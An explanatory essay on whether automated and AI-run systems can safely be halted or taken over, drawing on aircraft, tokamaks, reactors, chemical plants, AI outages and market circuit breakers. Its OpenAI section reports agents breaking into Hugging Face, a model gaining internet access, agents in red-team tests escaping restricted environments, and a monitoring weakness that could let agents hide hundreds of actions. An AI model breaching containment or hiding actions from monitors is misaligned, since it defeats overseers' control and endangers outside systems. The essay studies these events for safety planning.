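People can learn some of what superhuman programs have discovered. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2025 experiment by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal calculations and kept those that seemed teachable and new compared with human games. Four elite grandmasters improved their performance after studying positions that illustrated these concepts.

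The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train operators for conditions that only an optimizer has used. But the experiment involved only four people, all among the best players in the world, and the researchers had left out concepts that seemed hard to teach, so the result doesn't tell us how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn.

Training with a machine can also leave gaps in people's skills. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the spread of early chess computers and found that they helped players improve when human training partners were scarce. But the computers did not make typical human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes. Operators who practise only on a simulator where the optimizer works properly may similarly never learn to recognise its failures.

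### What games leave out

A chess player who takes over can see the whole position. The rules are fixed, the pieces stay where they are while she thinks, and the clock shows how much time she has left. The operator of a distillation column sees only sensor readings, may not know how long she has, and must think while the liquid keeps rising. Losing a game harms nobody, so researchers can let people fail hundreds of times, and players can take chances that would be reckless at a plant.

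In other ways, chess is harder. An opponent looks for the most damaging reply to every mistake, while rain affects the plant regardless of the operator's skill. The operator may also be able to return the column to settings she knows, but a chess player cannot take back the engine's moves. Because of these differences, a plant owner can't use success rates in chess to estimate how often a takeover would succeed.

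The method could still be useful. Engineers could use a plant simulator to score each operating point twice, once with the optimizer in control and once after a handover to an operator, then bar the optimizer from points where the second score is too low. Testing every point with real operators would take too long, so the engineers would need a model of how operators behave. Chess researchers could build models of human players because they had billions of recorded human games. There are no records of people running a column at settings that only an optimizer has used, so engineers would first have to collect some on the simulator.

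## What is done where no person could take control

Some machines go out of control faster than anyone can react, so a person could not take over at any operating point. Engineers have built such machines, including fighter aircraft that only computers can keep stable and fusion experiments that hold an extremely hot gas in a magnetic field. In both cases, engineers rely on protections other than manual control.

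### Aircraft that only computers can stabilize

If a gust lifts the nose of an ordinary aircraft, the airflow pushes it back down. This stability adds drag, because the tail has to push downwards to balance the lift of the wings. Designers can avoid this drag by making the aircraft unstable, but then the airflow pushes a rising nose up further.

The X-29, an experimental American aircraft the size of a fighter, flew from 1984 to 1992 and was highly unstable. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, report that a disturbance doubled in about 0.15 seconds in the worst flight conditions:

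disturbance after t seconds = starting disturbance × 2^(t ÷ 0.15)

If a pilot took one second to respond, the disturbance would grow to about 100 times its original size. The flight computers sent up to 40 commands a second, and in the 0.025 seconds between two commands a disturbance grew by only about 12%. These growth figures come from a formula that holds only for small disturbances. Practice would not help, because no pilot can react in a few hundredths of a second.

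The pilot still flew the aircraft in the sense that he chose where it went. He moved the stick, and the computers worked out how to move the control surfaces to follow his input while keeping the aircraft stable.

The X-29 had three digital computers, each with an analog backup. According to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021), if one digital computer failed, the other two kept working. If two failed, the aircraft switched to the analog computers, and it could still fly if one of those failed too. Analog computers calculate with electrical circuits instead of software, so a programming error in the digital computers would not affect them. NASA estimated that the whole system was about as likely to fail as a conventional aircraft was to have a mechanical failure.

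The designers were also cautious at first because they were unsure how well their mathematical models matched the aircraft. They limited how quickly the pilot could pitch the nose, since an unstable aircraft needs most of its control power to stop a movement that has begun. Test pilots then flew the aircraft in a gradually wider range of conditions until August 1987. Engineers used data from these flights to correct the models, and only then made the aircraft more responsive.

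### When every computer has the wrong information

The X-31, another experimental fighter, crashed on 19 January 1995 despite its redundant computers. Ice had blocked the probe that measured its airspeed. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the computer therefore adjusted the controls for a lower speed than the aircraft was flying. The aircraft began to swing in every direction, and its nose pitched up past 90 degrees to the airflow. The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, ejected and suffered serious injuries.

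Lang could have prevented the crash without flying by hand, by switching the X-31 to a backup control mode called R3. Slides from NASA state that he could have done this at any time before he lost control. But the probe's heater was not working, and sources quoted by the journalist Andrzej Jeziorski said that nobody had told Lang, either before the flight or when he radioed about strange readings. One of them said that Lang could have switched modes and landed normally if he had known. The slides blame "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, which seems harsh if Lang did not have that other evidence.

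The people who planned the flights had more information. Aerossurance's *Breaking the Chain* quotes NASA as saying simulations had shown that icing could lead to loss of control. The mission rules banned flying in cloud or rain because the probe had no working heater, but they did not specifically ban flying in other conditions where ice could form. NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator* says the aircraft had completed 292 flights, so a long test record had not ruled out a failure that simulations had shown was possible.

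Ice also caused false sensor readings on an F-35 fighter in Alaska on 28 January 2025. The nose wheel would not retract properly. While the pilot worked through checklists and held a conference call with engineers, ice formed inside the main landing gear, and all the valid sensors there indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The flight computers switched to the controls for ground use, and the aircraft became uncontrollable in the air, according to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*. The pilot ejected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska* puts the loss at $196.5 million.

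Backup sensors give much less protection when a single cause can disable them all. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if ice disables all three at once on one flight in 10,000, the risk of losing all three is about 100,000 times higher. Adding a fourth sensor of the same kind would hardly reduce that risk.

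The ejection seat is the last protection. It saved both pilots, but it does not protect anyone under the falling aircraft, so the harm from a crash also depends on where people allow the aircraft to fly.

### A learned controller for fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better than a round one but is more likely to drift up or down into the wall.

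In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network as the controller of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. They trained the network by trial and error on a simulator, then ran it on the real machine without further tuning. It read about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

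In one experiment the plasma was 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, and its vertical instability had a growth rate of 1.4 kHz. At this rate a disturbance doubles in about half a millisecond, roughly 300 times faster than on the X-29. It still grows by only about 15% between commands, close to the 12% growth between commands on the X-29. In both machines the controller acts often enough to correct a disturbance while it is small, which a person could not do.

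A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until a preset time, which was 0.087 seconds in the first test. The learned controller then took over, raised the current, made the plasma taller and moved it by 10 centimetres. Afterwards, it returned the plasma to its starting condition and lowered the current for a safe shutdown. The typical error in the plasma's outline was less than a centimetre.

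The researchers then tried more unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas in the same vessel for a fifth of a second. They thought conventional methods could probably control such a pair too, but only after extensive design work. A conventional controller tuned for ordinary plasmas might therefore be unable to take over from the network in that state, for much the same reason as the operator at the column.

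The network sometimes made the plasma easier to control. When its only goal was to hold the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability, although the researchers had not specified this. The goal people give an optimizer partly determines whether it moves a process towards or away from danger.

Learned magnetic control has since spread to other machines. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations on five tokamaks, including TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that such controllers reached their targets in the first discharge on DIII-D, an American tokamak. Learned control is still largely experimental. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey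 and colleagues, 2023) acknowledged that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional control, and worked on its accuracy and training time. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) tested a different neural-network controller on TCV and left its use in routine operation to future work.

Adishchev and colleagues used their learned controller only in simulation, to plan experiments on the Chinese tokamak EAST. Even in simulation, they used a conventional controller for the vertical instability and the learned one for the rest.

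### Why ending a plasma can damage the machine

When a tokamak loses control of its plasma, the result can be a disruption, in which the plasma loses most of its heat, within about a millisecond in many existing machines, and then its electric current dies away. Bandaru, Hoelzl and colleagues (2024), in *Axisymmetric predictions for mitigated and vertically unstable disruptions in ITER*, write that this is not a serious problem in small and medium-sized tokamaks but could be in ITER, a far larger machine under construction in France. The heat could damage parts of the vessel, and magnetic forces could strain the structure. Some electrons could accelerate to nearly the speed of light and melt the inner wall.

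ITER's full current will be 15 million amperes. According to Votta, Artola and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models*, this current has to die away within 50 to 150 milliseconds in a disruption, and the runaway electrons should carry less than 150,000 amperes. The entire plasma in the first TCV test carried that much.

ITER plans to shoot shattered pellets of frozen neon and hydrogen into the plasma as soon as its systems predict a disruption. The neon turns the plasma's heat into radiation, which spreads it more evenly over the wall. But too much neon can make the runaway electrons multiply. Bandaru and colleagues simulated a plasma drifting downwards. The runaway current peaked at about 3,000 amperes with a small dose of neon and at 8.5 million amperes with 30 times as much. The simulations were simplified, so these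 figures are not a forecast, but they show that an emergency stop can itself cause severe damage.

Votta and colleagues found that the conditions for avoiding a large runaway current are usually not met in plasmas of deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER is to use for fusion power, but they found one injection scheme that could work in theory. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) notes that a practical solution to disruptions "remains to be firmly established".

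Operators can also end a plasma gradually by lowering its current, but this often pushes it towards several kinds of instability. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) reports that most disruptions in a record-breaking campaign at the European tokamak JET occurred during this final phase. In one type of experiment there, raising the current by about 15% increased the disruption rate from about 20% to about 50%.

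Wang and colleagues used machine learning to plan a better shutdown for TCV in advance, then programmed the plan into the control system by hand. They think this is easier to apply to safety-critical machines than a learned controller that acts in real time, presumably because people can examine the plan before using it. After some early trials, five plasmas in a row ended at low current and energy. The researchers caution that the sample is small. A plan that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in 20.

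### What replaces manual control

Instead of a human takeover, these machines have several other protections, whose importance varies by machine. An aircraft has no safe state in the air, so it needs redundant computers that keep working after a failure. A tokamak can end its plasma at any time, so its safety depends more on doing so without damaging the machine. Both can also use a simpler controller that engineers understand well, such as the X-31's backup mode or the conventional controller for EAST's vertical instability.

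People decide whether to run the machine, under what conditions and with what goals. They have time to think about these decisions, which they would not have in a takeover. But the decisions still depend on knowing what could go wrong and telling the people involved, and this failed on the X-31.

### Whether a learned system can meet the same conditions

Engineers could accept machines like these because they knew the physics, tested for a long time and could limit the loss if control failed.

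The X-29's engineers could state how wrong their model was allowed to be. When Bosworth and Cox retuned the controls, they normally required a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, which means the aircraft could respond about twice as strongly as the model predicted before control became unstable. The operator in the earlier column example has a similar margin. Her corrections settle if the column responds up to twice as strongly as she expects, but beyond that the swings grow.

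Such a margin is harder to state for a neural network, because its response can change from one condition to another. Degrave and colleagues left measuring their controller's robustness to future work. But during training they varied the plasma's properties and stopped simulated runs that reached conditions the simulator was known to represent badly. This protects only against known weaknesses of the simulator.

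Testing can show where a learned controller works, as long as it stops learning before the tests. Adishchev and colleagues tested theirs in 1,024 simulated scenarios, and it held the plasma in the intended type of shape until the end in 58% of them. The rate was about 73% for target currents up to 300,000 amperes and 28% above that, where the researchers suspect some targets were impossible. The current and the width of the plasma largely predicted whether it would reach the intended type of shape, so engineers could restrict the controller to combinations where it usually does. But any errors in the simulator also affect these results, and tests on real machines are scarce. Wang and colleagues had nine runs and used two of them to fix a software problem, whereas the two X-29s made 422 research flights.

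If the controller keeps adjusting itself after the tests, the results may no longer apply. Engineers therefore have to test how an adaptive system adapts as well as how it flies. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* examines the 1967 loss of a rocket plane and its pilot. The plane was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system, though one accident does not show that adaptive control is unsafe.

The limit on losses is easier to check, because engineers can estimate the worst damage without understanding the controller's decisions. The TCV tokamak can withstand a lost plasma, so Degrave and colleagues could try a neural network on it even though nobody had measured the network's robustness. Anyone who wanted to use the same kind of controller on ITER at full current would first need good evidence that the machine could survive the controller's failure at the worst possible moment.

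## Whether halting an AI-run system leaves a safe state

An emergency stop can damage a large tokamak, and some ordinary industrial plants are also dangerous to stop or remain dangerous afterwards. Halting an AI-run system is therefore safer than taking it over only if people can tolerate the resulting state until they fix the problem.

### Heat that continues after a shutdown

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, which its operators can stop within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and operators can't stop them from giving off heat as they decay. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. It then falls much more slowly and is still significant weeks later.

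On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In the table below, the figures for the moment of shutdown come from KIT, a German technical university. The later figures were calculated by applying the general percentages to the size of the reactors.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|---|
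| Immediately | about 7% | 92 MW | 157 MW |
| One hour | about 2% | 28 MW | 47 MW |
| One day | about 1% | 14 MW | 24 MW |

After a day, each of the larger reactors would still have produced enough heat to boil away about ten kilograms of water a second.

The halt at Fukushima worked, but the tsunami that followed cut off the electricity, and the plant could no longer remove the decay heat, so the fuel heated up until it melted. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown* gives this loss of cooling as the cause of the accident. Reactors usually have emergency diesel generators and some passive systems to keep them cool after a shutdown (Touran, 2011), but the earthquake that triggered the shutdown at Fukushima also caused the wave that disabled the cooling. The owner of an AI-run plant could have a similar problem if a cyberattack forces the AI off and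 also damages the equipment that people need afterwards. The attackers in Ukraine did such damage when they erased the electricity companies' computers.

### A reactor that a kill switch could wreck

Stopping some plants may itself be dangerous. Gary Rathwell, who helped write the handbook of PERA, a planning method for industrial control systems, gives an example in PERA's *Process Plant Optimization Using AI*. He describes a high-pressure polyethylene plant, which compresses ethylene gas until it reacts to form plastic. By 1980, digital controllers could steady the plant's fast reactions better than operators could. If the controller failed, the operator could not correct the pressure quickly enough to prevent a violent release of gas that could break windows a mile away. But a kill switch "would probably destroy" the compressor building and kill everyone inside.

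The engineers therefore programmed fast automatic sequences. When the controller fails, a sequence identifies the plant's state, then gradually lowers the pressure, holds the plant where it is, or resumes circulating the gas at high pressure.

This is one engineer's account of his own work. Rathwell does not name the plant or explain how a sudden stop would destroy the building, so the case works better as an illustration than as evidence of how common the problem is. One weakness of the remedy is that a sequence has to identify the plant's state correctly and then take the right steps from there, whereas a spring-loaded steam valve closes whatever the plant is doing. If a learned optimizer moved the reactor to a new operating point, engineers would have to check that every sequence still ended safely.

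### Accidents during shutdown and restart

Someone usually has to restart the plant after a halt. *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, a digest from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), cites an industry body's finding that incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of the incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

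The first figure is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses and the digest does not explain whether it compares incidents per hour or in total. The digest also says most incidents happen during startup, which doesn't fit the board's own earlier count. CSB (2005) lists three incidents during the startup of continuous equipment among the 38 significant incidents the board had investigated since 1998, though others happened during other kinds of startup. Still, those three are about 8% of the total, which is a lot if a plant spends perhaps 1% of its time starting up. They killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

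The *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives several reasons why starting a plant after a shutdown is dangerous. Valves may be in the wrong position, and people may be tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to resume production. Many plants need manual operation during startup, and some start so rarely that their staff have little experience of it.

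Two accidents in the board's digest are directly relevant to AI-run plants. In 2002, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after it had stopped, injuring three workers. For most of those five weeks, the halt would have looked successful. Staff thought they had isolated the column, but steam was leaking through manual valves and heating 1,200 gallons of a raw material for dyes that had stayed inside, which slowly broke down into unstable chemicals.

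The other explosion killed two people at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, while staff were restarting a unit after a long stoppage to upgrade its control system. Operators had too little training on the new system, and the company had not done the standard safety review before startup. Plant owners could repeat these mistakes when they halt a process to repair its AI and then restart it with a controller that behaves differently.

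Because restarts carry a risk, stopping at every doubt is not always the cautious choice. Suppose operators get an alarm that has a probability p of being genuine. If it is genuine and they let the plant run on, the chance of an accident is a. If they stop and restart the plant, the chance of an accident is b. When the accidents would be equally bad, halting is safer if:

p × a > b

Suppose that in a hypothetical plant, ignoring a genuine alarm has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident, while halting and restarting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally bad one. Operators should then halt whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. If restarts were ten times as dangerous, the threshold would rise to 10%. Better restart procedures therefore make it reasonable to halt on weaker evidence.

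### Four ways to stop an AI

Unlike a reactor, a computer program does not keep producing heat after someone stops it. The danger is that stopping it leaves work unfinished and cuts off people who were relying on it. The extent of both depends on exactly what stops.

| What stops | What stays half done | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | A partly trained model, usually with a recent saved copy | The developer, and researchers who are waiting for the model |
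| One agent's task | Changes the agent has begun in files, accounts or databases | The user, and anyone whose data or money the task involves |
| A model that customers use | Tasks in progress, and products built around that model | Customers, until they have adapted to another model |
| A service that others depend on | All the work that runs through it | Customers and the people they serve, who may not know that any AI is involved |

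An agent's task most resembles the polyethylene reactor, because the result of a stop depends on when it happens. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. A stop can lose a record if the agent deletes each original before copying it, but leaves at worst a duplicate if the agent copies first. If the agent has already switched the payment system to the new database, customers whose records have not moved yet may be unable to pay.

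Programmers can prevent some of this by grouping steps so that the computer completes either all of them or none. They can't do this for emails the agent has sent or orders it has placed with other companies. Long tasks would need stopping points at which everything is consistent, and a stop command that lets the agent reach the next one. But if people stop the agent because they no longer trust it, they can't rely on it to tidy up, and a separate program or a person who understands the task would have to do so.

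### What programmers did without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban later that month. Economists compared Italian programmers with those in neighbouring and similar countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases of new software versions, and only by developers who had listed an organisation on their profile. The chance that such a developer released a new version on a given day was about 2.4% on average, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same developers' activity showed no significant change.

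A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with one of more than 36,000 users. Over the first four working days, the ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer lost time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

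Losing ChatGPT did seem to hurt developers' work over a longer period. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Code output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT raised productivity most for novices, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found over four days.

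A loss of around 6% would make this kind of halt fairly harmless. But ChatGPT had been available for only about four months, so almost every programmer in the data had learned to work without it. GitHub's own coding assistant and rival chatbots stayed available, and some Italians got around the ban with software that hides their location. The studies therefore measured the loss of one new tool among several, which is a poor guide to what would happen now if a company lost the agents that write most of its code.

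### Outages since 2025

AI services now fail often enough to give some idea of what a sudden halt does. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes how the network-testing company Ookla analyzed 3.7 million problems reported by American users between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. The company counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. Across four major AI services, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

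The increase partly reflects growth in users, since a service with many more users gets more complaints about the same fault. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. The count also doesn't measure harm. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an automatically written entry in an AI incident database, classifies a July 2026 outage as a service disruption without injury or other significant harm.

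People may get through a short outage by waiting. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of large language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and others dropped tasks or accepted a lower standard. Several misjudged how long their work would take. One student said she would not have joined the study if a programming assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Some also found that colleagues gave better help than the AI.

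The study had only ten volunteers, most of them in their twenties, so it can't show how common these reactions are. But it suggests why outages look harmless. If people postpone their work, the harm from a halt grows with its length, and we can learn little about a four-week outage from a four-hour one.

Customers who plan to switch to a rival service may find that it has failed too. Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* describes problems with several competing services at almost the same time. Nobody had confirmed a common cause, but the services may share internet infrastructure, and a fault there could affect them all, as the same ice affected the F-35's sensors.

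### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws.

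The order covered only some users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time. A provider that wants to stop only part of a service needs to build the controls beforehand.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, new sessions went to the user's default model or to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software also returned errors until the developers chose a different model. This resembled the proposal to replace a distrusted model with an older one, except that work in progress did not carry over automatically.

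The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Customers who used the models through the large cloud companies had to wait longer (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

The suspension was a mild test because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Hardly anyone could have lost the ability to work without it, and the models people had used the week before were still available. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, since its users included vetted government teams that defend computer networks. Nobody appears to have published a measure of what either group lost. If the order had come a year after release, companies would have had many more products and working habits to change.

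### The training pauses at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It reports that it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

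OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the work that stopped was meant to make AI safer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company gave safety research priority when it moved projects to more secure systems, but that many projects were still on hold in mid-August.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for smaller halts. Staff are expected to pause an activity when monitoring indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the formula for plants, b is close to zero here because stopping and restarting a training run endangers nobody, so OpenAI can stop on a weak suspicion.

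In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and the company fixed these before resuming training. The halt gave engineers time to look for weaknesses beyond the original error, which they might not have done with training still running.

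Outsiders have less reason to be sure that the restart was safe. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

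### Hospitals and power grids

OpenAI could pause training because no customer was using the unfinished models, and the finished ones kept working. It could save its progress and resume weeks later. It also made the decision itself and bore most of the cost, so it did not have to ask anyone else to give up something they needed.

A hospital could not halt in the same way if AI decided which patients nurses should see first or prepared orders for medicines, because patients would still need care and staff would have to take over those tasks immediately. If staff have lost skill, as the Polish doctors may have, switching the AI off would not restore the hospital's old level of care. Extra staff could help, but the hospital would need them throughout the repair, even if it took 11 days.

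Hospitals can stop some AI systems more easily. A program that drafts letters could be off for a week with little harm, and a hospital could postpone some routine examinations. How safely a hospital can stop an AI depends on how much of the AI's work is urgent, which may be hard to tell if several departments rely on the same service.

A power grid has even less margin for interruption, because supply has to match demand every second. If an AI that decides how much each power station produces stops, the stations can hold their last settings only until demand changes, so rule-based controllers would have to take over almost at once. Cutting off customers can protect the grid's equipment, but it also causes the power outages that the grid is meant to prevent.

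A grid operator could still pause the training of a new AI controller as easily as OpenAI paused its own training. The pauses of 2026 are therefore good evidence that developers can stop building a system, but they give little reason to think society can switch off a system it already depends on.

### When a halt is safe

A halted system has to stay safe for at least as long as people need to repair it and start it again:

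t_safe > t_diagnose + t_repair + t_restart

Here t_safe is how long the halted system remains safe. For a saved training run, that time is practically unlimited. A halted reactor remains safe only while its cooling works, and the column in Pascagoula remained safe for less than five weeks. When the government suspended Fable 5, customers could not know how long they would be without it, so they had no figure for the right-hand side.

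Whether t_safe is long enough depends on several things that an owner can check in advance:

- A safe state must be within reach from every condition in which the AI is allowed to run the process, including halfway through a task. If a sudden stop is dangerous, there has to be a tested sequence that does not depend on the AI.
- The supplies that keep the system safe, such as power and cooling, must survive the event that made the halt necessary.
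- Someone or something else must be able to do the urgent part of the work. A second AI service does not count if it relies on the same infrastructure or has the same flaw.
- Staff need a written way to restart, recent practice in using it, and evidence that they have removed the cause of the failure.

An owner can measure some of this by halting the system on purpose, first for an hour and then for about as long as a real repair would take. If even an hour's halt would endanger people, the owner needs a substitute already running before the AI stops.

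## What market circuit breakers show about pausing

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, and nothing has to take over during the halt. Computer programs do much of the trading, faster than anyone can follow, and no exchange expects people to trade by hand in their place. Investors keep the shares and money they had when the halt began, and trading usually resumes within minutes.

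### How markets stop trading

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading automatically when prices pass a preset point. The American market-wide breakers compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, with its level at the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
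| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Regulators have moved these thresholds in both directions. In 1998 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading for half an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, then about 4%. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports that the exchanges got the first threshold raised to about 10% that year, partly because they feared that early halts might set off panic selling. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) planned to replace the 10%, 20% and 30% thresholds with the current, lower ones in February 2013, but the change did not take effect until that April.

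NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* sets out price bands for single stocks. If a stock with a 5% band has traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band blocks freak trades, and the pause gives traders a chance to agree on a new price if there is a good reason for the move.

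Some exchanges also have pauses that last only seconds. CME, a Chicago exchange for futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now), uses them to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

Trading firms need a way to stop their own programs too. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit and capital limits. The European Union's MiFID II rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which immediately cancels all their unfilled orders. This stops a firm from buying more, but the firm still owns whatever its program has already bought.

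### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. Drum (2010) puts their value at about $4 billion. The program followed a simple rule, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*:

contracts to sell now = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

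The rule did not depend on price. If other traders passed contracts quickly back and forth, the volume rose and the program sold faster, even without more investors wanting to buy.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that sellers reducing their holdings, including this program, had sold about 80,000 in total, while buyers increasing theirs had bought about 50,000. Other traders had to buy the remaining 30,000 or so, and many of them presumably wanted to resell quickly.

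At 2:45:28 CME's system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. The pause came just as the contract reached its low for the day, according to IFM (2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) also dated the rebound from the pause.

The fund manager's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, and it kept selling until 2:51. The market therefore recovered without anyone stopping the program that had helped start the fall.

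CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery. The exchange has an interest in saying so, but the timing fits. However, a pause that starts only after a steep fall will often come near the lowest point anyway, and we cannot tell from one episode how soon prices would have recovered without it. There is some reason to think the market needed an outside interruption. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, so the exchange could not have counted on those programs to slow the fall.

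A five-second pause is too short for most people to reconsider anything, so programs, or traders who were already watching closely, must have placed most of the new orders. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well that day but might be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause also covered only one product. A second shortage of buyers, this time in individual stocks, began at about 2:45, just as the futures were starting to recover. The market-wide breakers did not trigger because the fall never reached their thresholds, according to the official report quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The price bands for single stocks were among the reforms that followed.

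### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

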